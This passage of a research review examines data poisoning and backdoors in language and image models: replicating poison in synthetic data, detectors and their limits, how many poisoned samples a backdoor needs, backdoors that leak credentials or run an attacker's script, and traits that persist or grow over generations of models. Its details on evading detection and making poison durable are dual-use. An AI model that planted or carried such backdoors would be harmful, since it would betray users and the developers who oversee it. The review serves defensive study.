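This gap matters most for backdoors. In the synthetic data, an embedded backdoor is a passage that describes how to reply to a certain question, placed in the middle of an answer about something else. The downstream model is never trained on an example of that question followed by the planted reply. It might learn the behaviour from the description, or it might only learn to write the same passage in its own answers. In the second case, the payload would keep spreading, but the attacker wouldn't have a working backdoor.

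The mixture does not solve this problem. Its ordinary half makes the upstream model respond to the trigger, but the developer's clean prompts don't contain the trigger, so only the embedded half gets into the synthetic data. The mixture therefore affects the downstream model the same way embedded poison alone would. Liang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the mixture does not guarantee high success downstream.

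In a later summary, *VIA*, Liang (2026) makes the broader claim that poison planted in an open-source base model can spread to "every model distilled from it". The experiments used one fairly small base model and prompts from datasets that the attacker knew. They show that such spread is possible under these conditions, not that it would reach every descendant of a public model. Liang also describes the poisoned samples as mutating while they copy themselves, but the infection rate counts only exact copies, so it is not evidence of mutation.

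### A detector based on surprise

Liang and colleagues tested whether a developer could find the embedded payloads with a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A sentence about a politician in the middle of a travel plan should make perplexity jump suddenly. The detector averages perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens and flags any example where this average exceeds a fixed limit.

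With a window of three tokens, the detector flagged 13.6% of clean examples. It caught 87.2% of poisoned examples when the payload was placed at random, 45.6% when the search chose the position, and 29.2% when linking sentences were also added around the payload. A window of seven tokens cut false alarms to 4.8%, but the detector then caught only 40.8% of poisoned examples with random placement and 11.6% of those with both a searched position and linking sentences.

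These tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, but only 2% of the 5,000 examples in the upstream training set were poisoned. On that set, the three-token detector would flag about 670 clean examples, along with 87 poisoned ones if the payloads were at random positions or 29 if they were blended. A reviewer would have to read between 9 and 24 flagged examples to find each poisoned one, which is tedious but possible in a set of this size.

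The detector could be more useful on the synthetic data, because so much of it is poisoned. Suppose it worked equally well on text that the upstream model generated, which the paper did not test. With 72% of 5,000 answers infected and a detection rate of 45.6%, it would flag 37% of the answers. A developer who knew that it normally flags 13.6% of clean answers would see that something was wrong without identifying any payload. Even for the blended payload about the politician, with 23% of answers infected and a detection rate of 33.2%, it would flag about 18%, which is too far above 13.6% to be chance in a set of 5,000 answers.

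### Counting sentences and reading samples

Perplexity is also an indirect way to look for a sentence that appears thousands of times. Each of the three payloads without a trigger had three wordings. If 72% of 5,000 answers contained one of a payload's three wordings, the most common wording would appear at least 1,200 times. The blended version varies the linking sentences, but the payload inside them has to stay the same to count as an infection. With 23% of answers infected, the most common wording would therefore still appear at least 380 times.

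A program that lists the most frequent sentences in a dataset would take a few minutes to write. In a normal collection of answers, the list would contain stock phrases such as polite closings, so a claim about a politician repeated in hundreds of unrelated answers would stand out. The same count should work on the upstream training data, where 100 poisoned examples with three wordings would give about 33 copies of each wording. Liang and colleagues measured stealth only against perplexity, so their results do not show that the attack would escape ordinary inspection.

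Self-Instruct's filters would not catch the payload, since they check new instructions for similarity and the payload is in the answers. Removing duplicate documents would not help either, because two infected answers share only one sentence.

A person reading a random sample would probably also notice the payload. If 23% of answers are infected, a sample of 20 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one payload. If 72% are infected, a sample of three has about a 98% chance. The published examples are also conspicuous. In one, an enquiry to an estate agent about gardens turns to a politician's character, and in another, an article about faint galaxies praises a technology company. One of the blended training examples breaks off mid-sentence and resumes with faulty grammar.

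Both checks have limits. A developer who collects millions of answers without reading any will not notice the poison, and an exact count would miss a payload that the attacker worded differently each time. But nobody has shown that such a payload would spread as well, and the drop in infection after blending suggests that varied payloads spread less. A count may also be less useful for the backdoors if each embedded passage came from a different question, though a reader should still find it strange that a recipe contains advice on how to answer a harmful request.

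The attack is easy to see partly because it spreads so well. An attacker would often need far fewer copies than these experiments produced, and an infection rate of 1% would be much harder to find by reading. A sample of 20 answers would have only an 18% chance of containing the payload. Counting repeated sentences would still reveal 50 copies in 5,000 answers.

### Answers that contradict their own payload

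Some infected answers undermine the payload. In one published example, the upstream model had to find two numbers that add up to 30 and have the largest possible product. Its answer included the false value of *e*, then a note that this is actually the value of pi, and then the correct product, 225. Several other examples contained criticism of the politician followed by a remark that opinions differ or that personal views were beside the point.

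The infection rate counts all of these as poisoned. A downstream model trained on the mathematical example might well learn the correction along with the error, and the criticism of the politician may have less effect when a call for balance follows it. Liang and colleagues mark such passages in their examples but do not report how common they are, so the infection rate overstates effective poison by an unknown amount.

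Some of the contradictions probably come from the attack itself. The model that wrote the linking sentences had to make an irrelevant claim sound natural, and one way to do that is to distance the text from the claim. In one blended training example, a character has the critical thought and immediately dismisses it. An upstream model trained on such examples would learn to write the dismissal too. Blending may therefore weaken each copy as well as reduce the number of copies.

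### Image generators that pass on backdoors

Researchers have built similar attacks for image generators and tested the downstream models directly. Developers use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, to make extra training images for classifiers. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on pictures in ten classes after adding a faint pattern to every picture in one class. The model then reproduced the pattern whenever a user asked for that class, without any trigger in the prompt, and the generated pictures had correct labels. The attack avoids the obstacle that stops ordinary poison in text, because a developer who wants a balanced set must request the attacker's class for a tenth of the images.

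Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, then tested them on pictures of other things with the pattern added. The classifiers assigned 63% to almost 100% of these to the attacker's class, depending on the pattern. A simple stripe pattern worked slightly better through the generator than when the researchers planted it directly in the classifier's training data (99.6% against 96.8%). A finely detailed pattern worked much less well by that route (63.3% against 98.8%), because the generator reproduced it imperfectly. When only half of the pictures in the attacker's class had the pattern, success rates fell to between 14% and 76%.

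Training a generator from scratch is expensive, so an attacker would more likely alter an existing one. Plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. With a more robust pattern and a modified training objective, the rate rose to 46.5%, although the test pictures contained a version of the pattern 2.5 times as strong as the planted one. Without the modifications that kept the pattern out of the other classes, the success rate was 0.2%, because a classifier can't use a pattern that appears in every class to tell them apart. Two standard defences, one that removes rarely active parts of the classifier and one that searches it for hidden triggers, failed to stop the attack.

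*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, Eidolon, in which the altered generator responds to trigger words that users might type by accident, such as a misspelled class name. A prompt for a cat that contains a trigger might produce a dog with a special pattern, which the developer then labels "cat". The pattern also fools automatic checks. When the researchers used a separate vision model to check the labels, it accepted 97% of these pictures, compared with 0.5% when the pattern had not been optimised for this purpose. A person checking the pictures would presumably notice the wrong labels.

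The attack's success depends on how often the trigger words appear in prompts. Al Nahian and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 generated images and measured an attack success rate of 50% when 0.5% of the prompts contained a trigger, 84% at 1%, 94% at 2% and almost 100% at 5%. Most of their experiments used 5%. They justify using misspellings as triggers by citing studies that found about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. At that rate, a one-word class name would be misspelled in up to 3% of the prompts for that class, or 0.3% of all prompts in a balanced set with ten classes. Only some of those misspellings would match a planted trigger, and developers who generate prompts from a list of class names would make none. The researchers also tried ordinary words that are typical of one class, which could appear more often, and got similar success rates.

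One defence uses a diffusion model to clean each picture before the classifier sees it. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 18.7%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 85.6% to 52.6%, a much larger loss than the gain from the generated data. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, 2026) reports high attack success for another poisoned generator, in tests that included road-sign classifiers.

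## How many poisoned samples it takes to change the trained model

Expanding a seed set usually produces more poisoned samples, but they make up a smaller share of the data. This helps the attacker if a model learns a payload after seeing it a certain number of times, but hurts if clean samples cancel out the poisoned ones. The evidence strongly suggests that simple backdoors need a fixed number of poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size. Other payloads are less predictable, and later training can undo some of the poison's effect.

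### 250 documents in small and large datasets

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as much text as that ratio gives. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and ran every combination three times.

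The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

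The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, nearly 80 times as many, so applying the result to current models requires some extrapolation.

A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The attack needed somewhat more samples when they were packed densely into the same training steps. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate updates matters too, which would make poison more effective when it is scattered through a large dataset.

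### Fine-tuning takes fewer samples

The number needed was smaller still when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished chatbots. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. When they trained Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed again did not depend on dataset size.

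For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

- attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^*x*, where *x* = 0.9^*k*

With no poison, *x* is 1 and the rate is close to zero. As *k* grows, *x* shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches 100%. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about five, from 32 to 37. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 measured, perhaps because the published coefficient is rounded, so the formula is more reliable for the trend than for the exact number needed.

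The threshold also depends on the training settings. In datasets of 1,000 examples, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

A more complicated backdoor needed far more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. The agent still did the requested work, and its reply never mentioned the extra action. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

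The runs showed no steady trend when sorted by poisoned share, so the number of poisoned samples again mattered more. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the GPT-3.5 experiments, where it varied a hundredfold. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on the same data mixture ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, despite almost identical training losses.

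The payload alone does not explain why Pallakonda and colleagues' threshold was so high. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned recordings to make an agent leak data every time the trigger appeared. Their trigger was a distinctive piece of text, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues' agent had to learn to distinguish one year from several others.

### Clean data can help the attacker

Clean examples teach a model to keep a backdoor inactive when the trigger is absent. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the agent leaked data on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 successful runs stayed within that limit. Agents that leaked more often would be much easier to catch, because a tester could see the leak without knowing the trigger.

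Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to produce a backdoor when used alone, but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples made it clear that the planted behaviour went with the trigger rather than with something else the poisoned examples had in common.

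Expanding a seed set into a synthetic dataset tends to automatically supply the contrast between clean and poisoned samples that a backdoor needs, because one generator writes both in much the same style. Diluting the poisoned samples with more clean ones may therefore make the backdoor more precise before making it weaker.

### An agent backdoor that needed far more poison

Poison in pretraining data has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed it through the whole process. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages:

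1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.
2. Preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, with a reward for correct results.

The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, and the other was a string of unusual characters. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

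These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. On a single attempt, the final rate was 50.9%. The rare trigger was much less effective, at 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% on one. Smaller models were less vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the final rates over 32 attempts were 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

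At the same dose, the poison's effect depended heavily on its form. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent achieved only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a pattern of response, but not something the model has learned as a fact. If so, a generator that rewrites a poisoned conversation as an explanatory article could make the poison more durable.

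Much smaller doses had little effect. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of all attempts. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, the models never produced it after any of the later stages.

This appears to contradict Souly and colleagues, but their documents were longer. They averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with about 200 here, so 250 of theirs contained roughly as much text as 2,500 of these. A large difference remains even after that adjustment, and there are several likely reasons for it:

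- Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas the command has to include the attacker's exact web address.
- The rare trigger appeared inside an unrelated request, and the agent had to add the command to work that didn't call for it. The ordinary trigger came with requests to set up software, where running a script is less out of place.
- Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during and immediately after pretraining, without any later training that could weaken it.

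The low-dose results are weak evidence on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this payload. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Dilution could explain the drop between the last two, but not the low rate for the smallest model, for which the poisoned documents made up the largest share. Each result comes from one run, and at the full dose, success rates in three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

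### What removes a backdoor

The content of the later training data seems to matter more than its quantity. Souly and colleagues tried to remove the German backdoor by training on German questions with English answers, which contradict the payload. About 100 of these examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought Pythia's close to zero. In a separate test on Llama 3.1, they put the poison at the start of fine-tuning and then needed around 100,000 harmless examples unrelated to the backdoor to bring the rate close to zero.

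*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes the successful removal of a backdoor, which made a model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. In a test with a lower dose, clean preference training deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes.

The agent backdoor survived preference training on data from the same public collection. Those preference pairs teach a model to handle harmful requests safely, which contradicts a backdoor that makes it answer them. They have little to do with running a script during a routine computing task, and would have little to do with recommending a travel agency. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't easily write examples that contradict it.

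### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues tested a payload closer to a travel recommendation. They pretrained models to favour one company over another, using one pair each of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company, then used 40 for training and kept the other 20 for testing. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

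Clean models scored 52% to 55% before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added and how much of the effect remained after tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison | Effect kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
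| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

At the lowest dose, the effect before tuning grew with model size even though the poisoned share stayed the same. This is consistent with the effect depending on the amount of poison rather than its share, because the larger models trained on more text and therefore more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at a share of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on about 260,000 to 280,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the shares differed tenfold. The shifts were less similar for another pair of models with similar amounts of poison, at 16.0 and 11.2 points, and model size may have its own effect.

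After tuning, the two largest models had lost most of the preference, and a hundred times more poisoned data made no consistent difference. The remaining shifts of one to three points may be noise, since there were only 20 test questions per pair of companies.

Larger models kept less of a planted preference but more of the agent backdoor. This may be because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about companies, but rarely affects behaviour that depends on a trigger. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the form of the poison, the later training and the measure of success.

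### Effects that follow the share

Some kinds of poison become weaker when a developer adds clean data. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of a covert trait depended on the share of the dataset that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned samples, and that the trait persisted despite eleven data-level defences.

Damage to a model's general quality also follows the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. With *ε* as the poisoned share and *C* and *a* as fitted constants, they found:

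- relative increase in perplexity ≈ *Cε*^*a*

The damage grows as the poisoned share of the data raised to the power *a*, so doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. In a simple model where the training objective changes smoothly with the share, *a* would normally be 2, and doubling the share would quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The researchers attribute this to rare but informative examples, which ordinary smooth models do not capture.

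When poisoning has no specific trigger or target, every corrupted sample pulls the model away from what the clean samples teach, which may explain why the proportion of corrupted samples matters. Clean samples don't counteract a rare trigger in the same way, because they don't contain it.

### The 220 poisoned tasks under two rules

The Self-Instruct calculation gave 220 poisoned tasks in 52,000 at a copy probability of 0.1, a share of 0.42%. In Souly and colleagues' smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, the attack needed up to 90 poisoned examples out of 1,000. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the attack would need 90 in a dataset of any size, but if it depends on their share, the attack would need 9%, or 4,680 in a set of 52,000.

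The attacker has more than twice the poison needed under the count rule, but less than 5% of what the share rule requires. The table applies both rules, and the threshold of about 1,000 for the credential-stealing agent, to several versions of the dataset.

| Dataset | Poisoned tasks | Poisoned share | At least 90? | At least 1,000? | At least 9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 52,000 tasks | 220 | 0.42% | Yes | No | No |
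| With 468,000 clean tasks added | 220 | 0.04% | Yes | No | No |
| A random tenth of the original | 22 | 0.42% | No | No | No |
| Ten times as many generated tasks | 2,200 | 0.42% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only 2,000 travel tasks, including all 220 | 220 | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, training on less of the synthetic data helps prevent it, but adding clean data does not. If it depends on their share of the dataset, adding clean data helps, but cutting the dataset at random does not. Generating ten times as much data matters only in the first case, where the model could then learn a payload that it would not learn from 220 poisoned samples.

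These thresholds are approximate, partly because researchers wrote poisoned examples that all showed the payload clearly, whereas a generator's copies vary. If only half of the 220 tasks conveyed the payload, those 110 would still exceed the lower threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only 20 examples at the highest learning rate tested, so even the 22 in the random tenth might be enough.

For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the count rule is the better guide. A recommendation for Quillfeather Tours is harder to judge because it has no trigger and clean travel tasks compete with it. Yan and colleagues changed a model's tone on one topic with 52 examples in a set of this size, so 220 could well be enough. But they don't show what would happen with many more clean examples on the same topic.

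The poison's effect probably depends on its share of related samples. If the set contains 2,000 travel tasks, the poison makes up 11% of them, regardless of how many algebra or grammar tasks the set also contains. Adding 2,000 clean travel tasks would halve that share to 5.5%, which might weaken the poison's effect more than adding 468,000 clean tasks on other subjects. None of these experiments compared the two.

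## What happens over successive generations of models

Few experiments follow more than one step in a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Most of these experiments track a personality trait or a social bias instead of a planted claim, and they use far less data than a commercial pipeline.

### A map from one generation to the next

Suppose a model trains entirely on synthetic data with an infection rate of *q*, then writes the next dataset, with an infection rate of *q*′. Let the multiplier *m* be the number of poisoned samples it writes for each one it trained on, when poison is rare and both datasets are the same size. A simple map from one rate to the next is

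- *q*′ = *mq* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*q*)

At low infection rates, the denominator is close to 1, so each generation multiplies the rate by about *m*. The poison fades if *m* is below 1, persists if *m* is exactly 1, and spreads if *m* is higher. As the rate approaches 100%, growth stops because few clean samples remain to infect.

Developers often mix synthetic data with clean outside text. If synthetic data makes up a share *w* of each training set, *wq* replaces *q* on the right-hand side, and the poison spreads only if *mw* is above 1. The table shows how the infection rate of the synthetic data changes from a starting value of 1%.

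| Multiplier | Synthetic share of training set | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 100% | 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

With a multiplier of 3, replacing half of the data with clean text slows the spread and caps the poisoned share at 50%. Replacing 70% reduces the poisoned share, but only by about a tenth per generation.

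The one-step results of Liang and colleagues give some idea of real multipliers. Ordinary poison made up 2% of their training data and at most 1.1% of the synthetic answers, so *m* was at most about 0.55 and usually much lower. The most successful replicating poison, which hides its payload in answers on unrelated subjects, went from 2% of the training data to 88% of the synthetic answers, which requires a multiplier of about 350 in this map.

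In practice, the multiplier is unlikely to stay constant. A dataset with only a dozen poisoned answers has fewer than the 20 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn a simple backdoor. The next model might not learn the backdoor at all, and the poisoning would end there instead of fading gradually. Clean text may also help less if a developer adds it to the synthetic data without removing any, because the number of poisoned answers stays the same. A payload tied to one subject has a lower ceiling, because it can appear only in answers to prompts that raise that subject.

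### Seven traits that mostly persisted or faded

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues ran the broadest test of such chains in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model one of seven traits, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice.

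Their main supervised test worked as follows:

1. They trained a chatbot on a small set of examples that showed the trait. They call these seed examples, although they used them for training and not in a generator's prompt.
2. This first model answered open-ended questions about work, health and other personal problems.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original chatbot on the answers, so only the text could carry the trait forward.
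4. The new model answered more questions, and the cycle continued.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if any model from the fourth successor onwards scored at least 15 points higher than the first model. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scores. This rule excludes smaller rises but includes runs with only a single late peak.

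Under supervised training, most traits held steady or faded. Optimism about luck grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40 answers. When the first model had trained on 26 examples, the score fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Two more examples of a trait should hardly weaken it, so the growth probably depended on chance in that particular run. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in a longer test it lasted for at least 20 generations. Commercial datasets are much larger still, so persistence may be more relevant to them than growth.

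The researchers also repeated runs in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the first model and changed only the later random choices, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the first model. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43 repeats, out of 60 attempts, so its growth was not just chance once a suitable first model existed.

The one-in-170 figure probably understates how often a trait grows, because retraining often produced a first model with little of the trait to pass on. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised a first model's score from 5 points to 40, and two more examples raised it past 80. Many retrained models scored below this jump.

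The second training method used free-form documents instead of answers. Each model continued neutral openings, such as a sentence about a student winning a science competition, and its successor trained on those documents. The researchers tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs (4%) showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per generation but held steady or faded with 50. Some of these cases recurred under different training settings, so they were somewhat more robust than the cases from supervised training.

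### Preference training made traits grow

The third method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. The latest model generated the preferred answer in each pair, and the original model generated the rejected one. This imitates a company whose users always prefer the newest version. Training for each generation started from the previous model's weights.

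Traits grew much more reliably under this method. In the main test, optimism about luck increased in every run with at least 80 pairs per generation, sometimes to an extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment very little.

When Roe and colleagues restarted every generation from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The score still rose only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped rising after the second generation. This may be because restarting keeps the gains from accumulating. If each round of preference training moves a model 10 points beyond its starting point, three continued generations reach 10, 20 and 30 points, while three restarted ones each reach 10.

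Continuing from the previous model is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. When the researchers repeatedly trained a single model on its own documents without restarting, they found no amplification. Under supervised training, hopelessness also behaved much the same whether or not they restarted. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate its predecessor, so the model is unlikely to overshoot it. Preference training also pushes the model away from the rejected answers, and the traits still grew when those answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original.

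The equivalent danger for a payload such as the Quillfeather recommendation is that a developer's preference data repeatedly favours answers that mention the agency. This could happen by accident if raters like confident, specific travel advice.

### Growth often damaged the writing

Under supervised and document training, models usually became less coherent as their traits grew stronger. One model's answers scored close to the maximum for optimism about luck but were mostly repeated emojis. Hopeless models apologised in endless loops, and one misaligned model produced a string of short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues consider this a natural defence, because a developer would notice the damage and probably discard the model.

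Their results also include exceptions. Sycophantic models became repetitive but stayed fluent while praising plans such as stopping medication. Preference-trained models mostly kept high coherence scores as their traits grew, although their sentences became much shorter. A developer who checked only whether the answers made sense could miss both problems.

A poisoned model can also keep repeating a false fact after it loses the ability to write sensibly about it. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a model trained on poisoned text for a long time still named Marseille as the capital of France after its explanations had turned into fragments resembling travel forum posts. However, this experiment kept feeding poison to one model rather than passing it through successive models.

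### Planted poison over five generations

Liang and colleagues tracked planted poison through five generations of models, fine-tuning each model after the first on data generated by the previous one. The attack success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first model, the only one trained on the original poison. The success rate of replicating poison remained stable and sometimes rose.

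A multiplier well below 1 would produce the drop. The stable result is weaker evidence of spread than it appears, because in most versions of the attack the payload was already in more than half of the synthetic answers after one step. At that level, the rate has little room to grow, and a multiplier of 1 would keep it steady. The test therefore can't distinguish poison that spreads from poison that each model only copies. A more informative test would dilute the infected answers to 0.1% of a clean dataset and measure whether their share rose again.

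In their short description of the test, Liang and colleagues do not specify the payload, the number of runs, or whether each model started from the original Llama 3 or continued from its predecessor. They say they calculated error bars for only some of their experiments.

Replicating poison seems to contradict the finding that traits rarely grow, but the two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

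| | Roe and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the first model learned | A broad trait | A specific claim or backdoor |
| Poison in its training data | Every example | 2% in the main experiments |
| Prompts for new data | Personal problems that invite the trait | General prompts, mostly unrelated to the payload |
| Start of each generation | Original model, or previous model in some tests | Not specified |
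| Measure | Average score for the trait | Share of successful attacks |

The prompts probably explain much of the difference between traits and ordinary poison. A mystical or hopeless model can easily express its trait when asked about loneliness, so nearly every answer can pass the trait on. Roe and colleagues believe their prompts made amplification more likely. By contrast, fewer than 0.3% of general prompts were related to the ordinary poison.

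A backdoor would need suitable prompts at every step to pass from one generation of models to the next. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) tested one step, in which the downstream model wrote its own answers and learned from probabilities supplied by the poisoned upstream model. The downstream model reliably learned the backdoor once a very small share of the prompts contained the trigger, and the backdoor's success rate climbed quickly as that share increased.

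The form of the payload probably matters as well. A model can express optimism in many ways, and each imperfect imitation may lose some of the trait. A fixed sentence that appears thousands of times is easier to reproduce exactly, which helps explain how replicating poison keeps its strength. But the poison started at 2% and became common in a single step, whereas the traits started in every training example and had less room to grow. Neither team used its own method to test the other's payload.

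Some claims about later generations go beyond this evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on self-modifying agents become stronger from one generation to the next. In the paper's test, all 40 payloads persisted in one agent framework. That is a serious weakness in the framework, but persistence in an agent's software doesn't show that a payload would grow over a series of retrained models.

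### Attackers who influence which outputs survive

Some developers show users several outputs and train the next model on the ones they choose. Malicious users can then shape its training data without writing any of it. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied this kind of attack with a mathematical model:

1. The current model produces several outputs.
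2. An ordinary user picks one of them, with a probability proportional to its appeal *u*.
3. A fraction *φ* of users are malicious and choose in the same way, but according to a different measure of appeal, *v*.
4. The next model trains on the chosen outputs, either alone or mixed with real data.

Let *U* and *V* be the average values of *u* and *v* across the current outputs. If users choose from a very large number of outputs and the next model learns its data perfectly, it produces each output as often as before, multiplied by

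- (1 − *φ*)*u*/*U* + *φv*/*V*

Wei and Zhang's main result is that the average appeal of the outputs to ordinary users keeps rising towards its maximum if malicious users tend to like the same things. If the two groups' tastes are opposed, the average may fluctuate or fall.

The formula can also describe how an advert spreads. Suppose 0.1% of outputs recommend Quillfeather Tours. Ordinary users are 80% as likely to pick a recommendation as any other output, while the 5% of users who work for the agency are 20 times as likely. While recommendations are rare, each generation multiplies their share by about 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.76. They would make up 1.4% of outputs after five generations and eventually level off at 20%, four times the agency's share of users.

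Wei and Zhang tested their theory with diffusion models that generated small pictures in ten classes, from aeroplanes to lorries. They assumed that users preferred the classes in that order. In each generation, the model produced 50,000 pictures, and the selection process kept 25,000. With unaltered preferences, aeroplanes became increasingly common. When the researchers reversed the 20% of recorded preferences that would do the most damage, the model shifted towards the classes that users liked least. Reversing a random 20% had a weaker and less predictable effect. Image quality did not decline noticeably in either case, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

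Mixing in real pictures brought the class proportions closer to those in the real data but did not restore the preferences of ordinary users. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data is not a sufficient defence. Their theory is consistent with this, since its guarantee of improvement over the real data also fails when the two groups have opposed tastes.

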